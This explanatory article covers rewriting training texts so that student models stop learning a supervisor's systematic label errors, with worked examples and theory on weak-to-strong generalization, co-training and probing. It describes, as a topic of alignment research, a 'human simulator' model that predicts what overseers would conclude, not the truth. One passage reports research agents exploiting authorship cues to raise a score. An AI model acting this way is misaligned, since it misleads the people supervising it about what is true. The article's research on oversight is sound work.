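# Rewriting training inputs to remove cues: paraphrasing, style normalization and counterfactual augmentation

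## What problem is rewriting the training inputs meant to solve?

Rewriting training inputs is a family of machine learning methods for datasets whose labels are partly wrong. Before training, a program rewords the texts, puts them all in one style, or adds edited copies of them, and leaves the labels unchanged. This is meant to remove features, such as a confident tone, that a model could use to predict which labels are wrong. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from authorship attribution, text anonymization, fake-news detection and clinical text, where researchers rewrite texts for other purposes.

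AI safety researchers are interested in rewriting training inputs because good labels are scarce. Developers want models to do work that people can't fully check, but somebody still has to tell the model which outputs are good. The *supervisor* is the person or model whose imperfect labels are used in training. The *student* is the model that learns from those labels, and it is usually more capable than the supervisor. Sometimes the student also becomes more accurate than its supervisor, which researchers call *weak-to-strong generalization*.

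### Supervisor and student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this situation into an experiment at OpenAI. They had no superhuman model for people to supervise, so a small language model played the human. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on the results. Another copy of the large model learned from the correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

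$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, PGR is 0.5. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of it.

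The basic effect has held up. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets with room for improvement. Raising PGR reliably is harder. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and got a PGR of 0.23 at best. A team of Claude agents then found a method that reached 0.97. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, it gained half a point, within the noise.

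### The truth, or what the supervisor would say

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores a PGR of zero. So weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student being somewhat bad at predicting the labels it is trained on.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) names two things a model could learn here. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself has inferred about the world. A "human simulator" predicts what a human would conclude from the same evidence and reports that. The two give identical answers on examples that the human labels correctly, so training on those examples favours neither. When the human labels an example incorrectly, only the simulator matches the label, so each labelling mistake pushes training toward the simulator.

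EleutherAI suggests a Bayesian explanation for why the student ever learns the truth. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but a pretrained student starts with a higher prior on the truth, and with limited data that prior can outweigh the evidence. Burns and colleagues saw signs of both effects. Their students often agreed with the supervisor more than the supervisor agreed with the truth, which means they were copying some errors, but larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warned against taking much comfort from this, because their students had no special ability to predict how small language models go wrong, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

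### A grader who trusts confident answers

Suppose a grader marks a thousand answers to factual questions as right or wrong. The grader knows the subject moderately well but gives too much credit to answers that sound confident and are laid out in neat numbered points. A student sees the same answers and learns to predict the marks.

In an invented example, a grader marks 1,000 answers, half of them right and half wrong. Within each half, 250 answers are confident and well formatted, and 250 are hedged and plain. The grader marks the right, confident answers and the wrong, hedged ones correctly, but it passes 60% of the wrong, confident answers and fails 60% of the right, hedged ones, making 300 mistakes in total. A student that reports the truth will match 700 of the marks. A student that passes every confident answer and fails every hedged one, regardless of what they assert, will match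 800. Training for agreement with the marks therefore selects the second student, even though it is right about the facts only half the time.

The damage is harder to see if the grader errs on 20% of those two groups instead of 60%. A student that knows the facts now does best to report them, but when it is unsure, the answer's style decides its prediction. Suppose the student gives a hedged answer a 60% chance of being right. The chance that the grader passed it is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so the student's best guess at the mark is "wrong".

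In this example, tone and layout are *cues*, which are features of the input that predict the supervisor's label or error but are irrelevant to the true answer. The *content* is the part of the input that is relevant to the true answer, here the factual claims and the reasons for them.

Such graders exist, though how badly they err depends on who they are and what they grade. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that when only one of two answers in a widely used preference dataset had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Reward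 models trained on this data favored the structured version in 89.5% of specially built pairs. The two percentages come from different sets of answers, so they don't measure how much training amplified the preference. Human judges shown the built pairs mostly preferred structure too, so some of the preference may be legitimate.

AI graders are now much harder to fool with tone or formatting, at least on questions with a clear answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made wrong answers assertive and right ones hesitant, and three recent models still picked the right one 92–99% of the time. When the wrong answer had professional formatting and the right one was plain text, they did so 91–98% of the time. Fabricated citations fooled the models far more often, lowering accuracy to 51–79%. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, four of five AI judges chose the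 answer with markdown (simple markup for headings, bold type and lists) 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers of the same pairs, though there were only 30 pairs. A plausible explanation for the difference is that layout matters most when the content doesn't settle the question.

A cue in the data also doesn't always stop the student from improving on its supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the standard example of cows, which mostly appear in pastures, and camels, which mostly appear in deserts. In the paper's regression model, a student with enough labelled examples always beats its supervisor if atypical pictures, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the student's and the supervisor's training data. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited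 examples.

### Why hiding the grader's notes is not enough

Suppose the dataset also has a column for the grader's comments ("clearly an expert") and a column that names the AI model behind each answer. Deleting both before training the student is an obvious and worthwhile precaution. When Burns and colleagues added to every prompt a sentence that revealed the supervisor's label, average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002.

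Even after the columns are deleted, the answer still has the tone that led the grader to write "clearly an expert." It can also reveal its source. If the grader is lenient toward one company's model, a student can learn that leniency from the model's punctuation without seeing the model's name. The punctuation is then a *proxy*, a feature left in the student's input from which a removed or withheld cue can be inferred.

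Current models are very good at detecting such proxies. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single story, news article or op-ed and asked which AI had written it, with no list of candidates. The three best models named the right company for roughly 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The habits they cited included spaces around dashes (Claude), a missing comma before "and" in lists (GPT) and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks (Gemini). The best model identified the right lab for only 35% of the texts from eight other labs.

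A text's topic also reveals something about its source. Given five topic keywords from each of 34 new research papers and asked who works on the problem, Claude Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model was given the full text and asked directly for the author.

These experiments show that a capable reader can find the information, but not that a student will use it when it is given only marks. The nearest case comes from Wen and colleagues, who collected coding solutions from several models so that no single model's style would dominate. Their research agents weren't told which model had written each solution, but they grouped the solutions by probable source, found which groups contained more correct code, and used that to predict correctness. However, the agents were trying to raise a score and had far more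 freedom than an ordinary student has, and their shortcut tracked true correctness rather than a supervisor's mistakes.

### Changing the text itself

If the cue is in the text, the remaining option is to change the text with a model or program called the *rewriter*. In the grader's case, the order matters. The grader marks the original answers, the rewriter then transforms them, and the student sees only the transformed answers with the original marks.

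The table shows what might happen to one answer to the question "Does bread stay fresh longer in the fridge?" The answer is wrong, because starch in bread hardens faster at fridge temperature than at room temperature, but our grader has passed it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | **Absolutely!** The science is clear: (1) Starch hardens more slowly in the cold. (2) Bread therefore goes stale later in the fridge. |
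| Paraphrased | Without a doubt. It is well established that cold slows the hardening of starch, so a loaf in the fridge takes longer to go stale. |
| Normalized to a fixed style | Starch hardens more slowly in the cold. Bread goes stale later in the fridge. |
| Counterfactual pair, confident | Starch certainly hardens more slowly in the cold, so bread will definitely go stale later in the fridge. |
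| Counterfactual pair, hedged | Starch perhaps hardens more slowly in the cold, so bread will possibly go stale later in the fridge. |

*Paraphrasing* means rewording a text while trying to keep its meaning. Here it has removed the bold type and the numbering but kept the confident tone, which a rewriter with no instructions about tone could easily treat as part of the meaning. *Style normalization* puts every answer in the dataset into the same style or format, in this case short declarative sentences with no markers of certainty. *Counterfactual augmentation* leaves tone in the data and adds copies of the answers in which only the tone has changed. If an answer and its copy have the same mark, tone can't predict the mark within that pair.

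All of these versions leave the grader's errors in place, so the wrong answer about bread is still marked as a pass, but they change whether the student can predict that pass from its input. In the first invented dataset above, a student with no access to style can do no better than report the truth, although real errors behave like harmless noise only under certain conditions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) states the general principle that a student inherits the supervisor errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error. The theorems cover linear students, so applying the principle to rewritten text is an extrapolation.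 If it holds, removing tone from the input should leave the student unable to represent errors that depend on tone.

In an early experiment, Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase each input and penalized it for answering the two wordings differently. They saw no improvement on a selection of language tasks. This is weak evidence against rewriting as described here, because the original wording stayed in the training data and nobody had established that the supervisor's errors depended on the wording.

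Whether a rewrite helps depends on how much of the cue signal it removes, how much useful information it removes with it, and how capable the student is compared with the rewriter. Removing more of the cue tends to remove more useful information, because style and truth are usually related. "Perhaps" can be padding, or it can tell the reader that the evidence is thin. When Hosking and colleagues told models to answer cautiously, their own check found fewer factual errors than in the ordinary answers, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and asserted less. A normalizer that strips every hedge would also remove the useful information that some hedges carry.

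A rewriter can remove only what it recognizes as style, and a student stronger than the rewriter may recognize more. This ability is improving fast. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the account behind 17% of recent Reddit comments, and Claude Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, identified 31%. Recognizing a Reddit user is a different task from predicting a grader's mistakes, so these figures don't show how much a student would recover from rewritten answers.

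## When does removing a cue turn supervisor errors into harmless noise?

Rewriting helps only if the student can no longer tell which marks are wrong. In 1998, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell found a sufficient condition for this while working on a different problem. Under their condition, the supervisor's errors look random to the student, who can average them away given enough examples. Rewritten text almost never fully meets the condition, but weaker conditions are often enough.

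### The co-training condition

Blum and Mitchell developed co-training to classify web pages with only a few labels. It requires each page to have two sets of features, or "views", such as the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. One classifier learns from each view, and each labels new pages for the other. Wang and Zhou (2017) recount in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* that Blum and Mitchell proved this can make weak classifiers arbitrarily accurate if the views are conditionally independent, meaning that among pages of the same true class, one view carries no information about the other.

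To apply this to a supervisor and a student, let $E$ be the evidence the supervisor uses, $X$ the student's input and $Y$ the true answer. The condition is

$$P(E, X \mid Y) = P(E \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

If the condition holds, nothing in the student's input distinguishes the right answers the grader failed from the right answers it passed, and the same is true of wrong answers. The student therefore can't learn which answers the grader misjudges.

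Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, use this to turn co-training into a problem of learning from noisy labels. The noise has just two rates, which don't vary with the input. Call them $m$, the share of right answers that the grader fails, and $w$, the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the student's input gives an answer a probability $p$ of being right, the chance that the grader passed it is

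$$P(\text{pass}) = w + (1 - m - w)\,p.$$

This increases linearly with $p$ as long as the grader passes right answers more often than wrong ones. A student that learns to predict the marks therefore ranks the answers exactly as it would if it had learned to predict the truth. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, some algorithm then approaches the best accuracy the student's input allows, even if the supervisor is only slightly better than chance. Their proof also requires some answers to be almost certainly right and others almost certainly wrong, so that the algorithm can estimate the noise rates from the marks alone.

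### A worked example

In another invented example, half of the answers are right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are confident. The grader passes every right answer, 60% of the wrong confident answers and 10% of the wrong plain ones. It therefore passes 35% of all wrong answers, so it misgrades 17.5% of all answers.

Suppose the student can tell right from wrong by the content, has unlimited examples, and predicts the more likely mark. If it can see the tone, it learns that the grader passes 60% of wrong confident answers, so it passes all of them. These are a quarter of all answers, so the student does worse than the grader.

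If the tone is removed, all wrong answers look alike to the student, and the grader fails 65% of them. Since "fail" is the more likely mark for a wrong answer, the student learns to mark every answer correctly, even though the grader's mistakes, which make up 17.5% of its marks, are all still in the training data.

Removing the tone can also increase the student's errors. If 90% of the answers are confident, the grader passes 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% of the wrong answers. Without the tone, "pass" is then the more likely mark for every wrong answer, so the student misgrades all of them.

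| Confident answers | Can the student see the tone? | Wrong answers the grader passes | Grader's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 60% of confident, 10% of plain | 17.5% | 25% |
| 50% | No | 35% of all | 17.5% | 0% |
| 90% | Yes | 60% of confident, 10% of plain | 27.5% | 45% |
| 90% | No | 55% of all | 27.5% | 50% |

This student gets a group of answers right if most of the marks in that group are correct, and removing the cue merges groups that it could previously tell apart. If most marks in the merged group are correct, the student stops reproducing the supervisor's errors. If most are incorrect, it keeps those errors and also gets wrong the plain answers that it used to get right.

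### Moving the cutoff

The failure at 90% comes from forcing the student to choose the likelier mark. A student that reported probabilities instead would give wrong answers a 55% chance of a pass and right answers a 100% chance, so any cutoff between the two would separate them perfectly. Blanchard and colleagues show that, in general, label noise of this kind moves the correct cutoff without changing the ranking. Here the cutoff moves from 50% to 77.5%, which is the chance of a pass for an answer that is as likely to be right as wrong.

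The cutoff also matters where removing the cue worked. With half of the answers confident and the tone removed, a student that uses the ordinary 50% cutoff instead of the correct 67.5% passes any answer with more than about a 23% chance of being right. This does no harm if the content always shows whether an answer is right, as the example assumed, but the student would be much too lenient on hard questions.

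In this example, a student that sees the tone could use a higher cutoff instead of having the cue removed, since even wrong confident answers pass only 60% of the time. But this works only for answers whose content is clear. With the tone visible, a plain answer that is 70% likely to be right has a 73% chance of a pass, while a confident answer that is 40% likely to be right has a 76% chance. The student therefore ranks the worse answer higher, and no single cutoff can fix that. With the tone removed, the plain answer's chance is 80.5% and the confident answer's is 61%. For the grader in the previous section, a cutoff doesn't help even when the content is clear, because wrong confident answers have a 60% chance of a pass and right hedged ones only 40%. Without the tone, right answers have a 70% chance and wrong ones 30%.

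To choose the cutoff, the developer has to estimate the noise rates without knowing the true answers. The formula above suggests a way to do this. An answer that is certainly wrong has $p = 0$ and a pass rate of $w$, and one that is certainly right has a pass rate of $1 - m$, so the lowest and highest predicted pass rates give estimates of $w$ and $m$. Blanchard and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, after making 10% of the labels in one class and 25% in the other incorrect. The estimates were 11% and 6%. A more careful estimator, based on the trade-off between false positives and true positives, gave 13% and 26%. Other researchers have had better results with the simple method. Blanchard and colleagues added their errors at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well either estimator works when errors still depend on the input. A small set of answers checked by experts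 would be a safer basis for the cutoff, if the developer can afford one.

### When the student can still guess the cue

So far the tone has been either fully visible or completely gone. A real rewrite will usually leave proxies for it. Go back to the case where half of the answers are confident, and suppose that after rewriting the student gives a particular answer a probability $q$ of having been confident. If the answer is clearly wrong, the chance that the grader passed it is

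$$0.6q + 0.1(1 - q) = 0.1 + 0.5q.$$

This exceeds one half only when $q$ exceeds 0.8. Below that, the student can partly infer the original tone, but its best prediction is still "fail". So a rewrite doesn't have to erase the cue completely, at least for clear-cut answers.

The threshold applies to each answer separately, so two rewriters can leave the student with the same average accuracy at guessing the cue but lead to different error rates. For example, after one rewriter, the student might guess the original tone of every answer with 75% confidence. After another, it might identify the tone of half the answers with certainty and guess at random on the rest. Its average accuracy is 75% in both cases, so a developer who measures only the average would rate the rewriters equally. With the first, $q$ never exceeds 0.75 and the student makes no mistakes. With the second, a quarter of the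 wrong answers are recognizably confident and the student passes all of them, so it misjudges 12.5% of the pile.

The figure of 0.8 also depends on the grader. If the grader passes a share $w_1$ of wrong answers with the cue and $w_0$ of those without it, the threshold is

$$q^* = \frac{0.5 - w_0}{w_1 - w_0}.$$

If the grader passes 80% of the wrong confident answers instead of 60%, the threshold for $q$ falls to about 0.57. If the grader passes 45%, a student that knows the facts would do no harm at any value of $q$, even with the tone fully visible.

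Predictions about unclear answers are more sensitive to tone. Suppose the content gives an answer a 20% chance of being right. The chance of a pass is then 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.5q), which exceeds one half once $q$ exceeds 0.55. With no information about the tone, $q$ is 0.5 and the student correctly predicts "fail", but a slight hint of confidence is enough to change its prediction. This is a problem because developers most want a student's help on questions where the right answer is hard to see.

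These numbers all describe a student with unlimited data that fits the marks as well as possible. A student with less data may stay closer to the truth if its pretraining favors the truth, as EleutherAI suggests. The thresholds describe what training rewards, which a real student may not fully learn.

### Labels with the same accuracy and different errors

Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes. They took a mid-sized model's internal representation of the questions in SciQ, a science question dataset, and trained linear classifiers on it to serve as supervisor and student. The supervisor could use only the first $k$ features of the representation, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. The supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled 13,000 more for the student.

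The student barely improved on its supervisor. On test questions, it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, which shows that it had learned the errors. Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. This time the student was far more accurate than its labels.

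The case that mixes systematic and random errors is the closest to an imperfect rewrite. Burns and colleagues added varying amounts of random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student's accuracy ended up close to the original supervisor's, because the student averaged out the random flips and kept the systematic errors. A student trained on partly cleaned text should likewise lose the errors that the rewrite has made unpredictable and keep the rest. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments changed the errors and left the student's input alone, whereas a rewriter changes the input and leaves the errors alone. The extrapolation is reasonable because the mathematics depends only on the relation between errors and input. However, a linear classifier trained on 13,000 examples is a much simpler student than a fine-tuned language model.

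The mixed case also explains why adding noise to the labels to make errors unpredictable doesn't help. The noise hides the systematic errors for a while but doesn't remove them. When Burns and colleagues added noise in their main experiments, the supervisor's labels were harder for the students to imitate, especially early in training, but the students didn't end up more accurate.

A second set of experiments used full language models and several datasets. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. One set had the errors of a real small model, and another had random errors. In others, the errors were on the longest examples, on the shortest, on those where a large model trained on correct labels was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct. The students' results varied greatly across these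 sets.

In the set with errors on the longest examples, length predicts every error. Students learned these errors much faster than those of a real small model. With the small model's errors, students often improved at first and only later started to copy mistakes. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. So stopping early may protect a student from subtle errors, but if the errors follow an obvious cue, there is little time to stop before the student learns them.

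Burns and colleagues also used a training method that makes students copy the supervisor less. It adds a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. On ordinary language tasks, this raised average PGR to about 0.8. When the prompt contained the supervisor's label, PGR with the same method was only 0.05, with large differences between tasks. The method mostly fails when the student can read the supervisor's errors directly from the input, though it helps when they are harder to learn.

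Burns and colleagues point out that random errors are a poor model of human errors. An experimenter can easily pick an error pattern that a student will ignore, but the developer has to work with the errors people make.

### When independence holds only in part

Even a perfect style rewrite can't make the co-training condition hold exactly when the grader and the student read the same answer. The rewrite removes only the dependence that comes from tone. Both still see the content, and the grader's mistakes depend on it. For example, a grader who thinks that the fridge keeps bread fresh will pass an answer that says so in any tone, and a student can learn this error from the answer's topic and claims.

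Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from a more basic objection to treating supervisor errors as noise. If the supervisor is a model or a fixed rule, its label is a function of the text, so it gets a particular text wrong every time or never, and there is no randomness to average out. A student that can represent the supervisor's rule could copy it perfectly. Any theory that treats the errors as noise therefore needs a reason why the student would not do so.

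It helps to see first what happens under full independence. Consider only the wrong answers. The grader misjudges a share $\alpha$ of them and the student a share $e$. If their mistakes are independent, the student disagrees with the mark whenever exactly one of them is mistaken, so their rate of disagreement is

$$d = \alpha(1 - e) + (1 - \alpha)e = \alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)e.$$

Training pushes $d$ down, which also pushes $e$ down if $\alpha$ is below one half. The student that agrees best with the grader is then the one that makes no mistakes. If $\alpha$ is above one half, training pushes $e$ up instead, as happened when 90% of the answers were confident. Lang and colleagues restate Blum and Mitchell's result as the bound $e \le (d - \alpha)/(1 - 2\alpha)$.

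Researchers have since weakened the assumption. According to Wang and Zhou, Steven Abney showed that co-training also works if the two views are only weakly dependent, and Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues then replaced independence with a property called expansion. Lang and colleagues adapt expansion to a student that learns from a weaker supervisor.

Their version starts from a text's neighbors, which could be its fluent paraphrases. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a review but labels many of its paraphrases correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can copy the mistake only by contradicting those correct labels, so it matches more of the supervisor's labels if it labels the review correctly.

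Expansion measures the strength of this pressure. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled texts that the student gets right, and suppose it makes up 50% of the correctly labelled texts in its class. If the expansion is $c$, the set's neighbors include at least $c$ × 50% of the mislabelled texts in that class. Full independence gives $c = 1$. If the mislabelled texts have no correctly labelled neighbors, $c = 0$ and nothing pushes the student away from the errors.

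For a student that gives every text the same label as its neighbors, and under some further technical conditions, Lang and colleagues prove that the true error in a class is at most

$$d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of a class and the student disagrees with it on 20%. With $c = 0.8$, the bound on the student's error is 16%, so the student must be more accurate than its supervisor. With $c = 0.4$, the bound is 28%, which does not guarantee any improvement. A more general version makes the more realistic assumption that the student gives most texts the same label as most of their neighbors.

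Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into vectors. To find neighbors, they used a paraphrasing model to reword the reviews with both words blocked, and GPT-4 to write versions containing the word that matched the review's true sentiment.

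Among negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, the measured expansion was 0.85, and the student was wrong at most 4% of the time in five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, the expansion was 0.50, and the student was wrong up to 35% of the time. The theory had predicted an improvement for the negative reviews but not for the positive ones. This is little more than a consistency check, because it covers a single dataset with two classes and the researchers could only estimate the expansion with a heuristic.

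This experiment used paraphrases only to measure the expansion. The student trained on the original reviews, with "incredible" and "horrible" still in them, and still corrected many errors in one class. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that counts words could put all its weight on those two and reproduce the rule exactly. SentenceBERT vectors mix the two words with everything else in the review, so they are harder to isolate. How predictable the errors are therefore depends on the student as well as the text, and a student that can isolate a cue in the original may need a more thorough rewrite.

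The practical goal of rewriting is to make each mislabelled text look like many correctly labelled ones. If the grader misjudged an answer because of its tone, a style rewrite does this, since similar answers in a different tone will usually have correct marks. A style rewrite doesn't help with the answer about bread if the grader passed every answer that recommends the fridge.

### Mismatched data and similar models

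Independence can also fail because the supervisor and the student learned from different mixtures of data. Liu and colleagues derive how this affects the gain in their regression model. Write $s_{\text{sup}}$, $s_{\text{stu}}$ and $s_{\text{test}}$ for the share of atypical pictures, such as cows in deserts, in the supervisor's data, the student's data and the test. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, the part of each model's error that comes from the background is proportional to

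$$\text{supervisor: } (s_{\text{test}} - s_{\text{sup}})^2 \qquad \text{student: } (s_{\text{stu}} - s_{\text{sup}})^2.$$

If the student's pictures have the same mix as the supervisor's, the student's term is zero. If the shares are instead 40% for the supervisor, 10% for the student and 50% in the test, the supervisor's term is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. The student is still better at filtering out ordinary label noise, but it does worse than the supervisor overall if the typical and atypical groups differ enough.

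The pattern also appeared on four image classification benchmarks with real vision models. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. Students whose supervisor was trained on data with few or no atypical pictures gained on all four benchmarks when their own data was equally lopsided, but gained less as it became more balanced.

That problem applies only partly to rewriting as a way to balance a cue in the student's data. In these experiments, the biased supervisor had to label the extra atypical pictures, which it handled least well. With rewriting, the grader has already marked the original answers, so it never has to judge unfamiliar material. The problem applies more directly when a developer collects new, balanced examples and has the same biased supervisor label them.

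Liu and colleagues also propose a repair that doesn't require knowing what the cue is. After the usual training, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss function that penalizes it less for confidently contradicting a label. They tested this on heavily mismatched data, in which atypical pictures made up 50% of either the supervisor's or the student's data and kept their original low share in the other's. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, benchmark and setting. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the benchmarks.

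Retraining on the student's most confident examples works partly for a less reassuring reason. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, those examples included fewer atypical pictures, so retraining brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's without breaking the link between background and label. In the worked example above, a student that sees the tone would be most confident about right answers and plain-sounding wrong ones, and least confident about confident-sounding wrong ones. Keeping the most confident 75% would discard that last group, which contains most of the grader's errors. But every confident-sounding answer left would then be right, so "pass right answers" and "pass answers that are right or sound confident" would fit the remaining data equally well. Which rule the student learned would depend on which was easier to learn.

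The regression model also predicts that a student gains more if it represents the data differently from its supervisor. Wang and Zhou reach a related conclusion for co-training, where two classifiers can improve each other if they disagree enough at the start, and stop improving after some rounds as their disagreement and error rates settle. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two language models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce given their accuracies. They found that students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

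If that trend continues, developers will find it harder to get independent errors by choosing a different model as supervisor. Rewriting can instead make the text the student reads differ from the text the supervisor read, even if the two models are closely related. But it can't make their errors independent where both models make the same mistake about the content, because the rewritten text has to keep that content.

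## How can one tell whether a cue has been removed?

The obvious check is to train a classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the cue from the rewritten text. The developer can do this because it still has the original answers and knows which ones sounded confident. Any information about the cue that remains in the rewritten text is the *leftover signal*. A probe's score is easy to misread because it depends on the probe as well as on the text.

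### Mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of the answers are confident, someone who hasn't seen a particular answer has one bit of uncertainty about its tone. More generally, the uncertainty about a two-way cue with probability $p$ is the binary entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the cue is certain. The *mutual information* between the cue $C$ and the rewritten text $T'$ is the average amount by which reading the text reduces this uncertainty:

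$$I(C;T') = H(C) - H(C \mid T').$$

If it is zero, no student can infer the cue, however capable it is.

By the data-processing inequality, a rewriter that receives only the original text $T$ can't increase the text's mutual information with the cue, so $I(C;T') \le I(C;T)$. This is because everything in the rewritten text comes either from the original or from random choices unrelated to the cue. The inequality may not hold if the rewriter also receives the grader's comments or the name of the source model, so developers should delete those columns before rewriting, not just before training.

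Mutual information does not measure how hard the cue is to find. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that replacing every distinct sentence with a distinct integer preserves all of its mutual information with any label. By the same logic, a deterministic rewriter that never turns two different answers into the same text leaves the mutual information unchanged, since one could in principle trace each rewritten answer back to its original. The tone might still be gone for practical purposes. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for data as complex as text.

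### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that counts only what a given class of models $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T' \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid T').$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid T')$ is the lowest average log loss any model in the class can reach when predicting the cue from the text. The log loss on one answer is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave to the correct tone. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the lowest average log loss without the text. If the class contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

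Processing a text can increase its usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, the encrypted and plain versions are equally informative about any label, but a real language model can use almost none of the information until the message is decrypted.

A rewriter could also accidentally make tone easier to detect. The original answers might express confidence in hundreds of ways, many of them too rare for a simple student model to learn. If a paraphraser detects the confidence and renders it as "without a doubt" every time, it adds no information about the tone, but a student that only counts words can now detect it.

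There is one measured case of usable information rising after a rewrite, but the rise was small and may not have come from rephrasing alone. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over Etsy listings, and fine-tuned a small Llama model to predict those decisions from the text. After GPT-5-mini rephrased older listings, the usable information about the decision was 0.018 bits higher (standard error 0.008). But the rewriter also saw the listing's other fields, and its instructions included an example that asked for more clicks and sales. The decisions may also have changed if GPT-5-mini made them afresh on the new text.

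A developer can estimate usable information from a finite dataset, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, provided the class of models isn't too complex. But the estimate applies only to that class. Xu and colleagues found that when features were trained to prevent one type of neural network from predicting a sensitive attribute, another type could often still predict it. For rewritten training data, the natural class to test is the student's own, by fine-tuning a copy of the student to predict the cue.

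### What a probe's accuracy proves

Any real probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, because its log loss exceeds the true remaining uncertainty by an amount that depends on how far its probabilities are from the correct ones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) explain this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe. Many people who study what neural networks represent had preferred simple probes, worrying that a powerful one would learn the task itself and reveal little about the network. That worry matters less here, because if a powerful probe can learn to detect the tone in rewritten answers, a powerful student may be able to as well.

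Accuracy gives a lower bound too. Suppose the cue is balanced and a probe guesses it correctly a share $a$ of the time. Anyone who has the text can work out the probe's guess, and would then know the cue if told whether the guess was right. The uncertainty about the cue given the text is therefore no greater than the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is at most $H(a)$. So

$$I(C;T') \ge 1 - H(a).$$

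If a probe predicts the cue with 90% accuracy, at least 0.53 bits of the original one bit survive. At 60% accuracy, the bound is only 0.03 bits. If the cue is unbalanced, $H(C)$ replaces the 1 in the bound. For example, when 90% of the answers are confident, a probe that always guesses "confident" is right 90% of the time, and the bound is correctly zero.

A probe that does no better than chance on a balanced cue gives a lower bound of zero on the mutual information between the text and the cue. Mutual information is never negative, so this bound rules nothing out. Probing can therefore show that a cue remains but not that it has been removed, because a better probe, or the same probe with more training data, might still find it.

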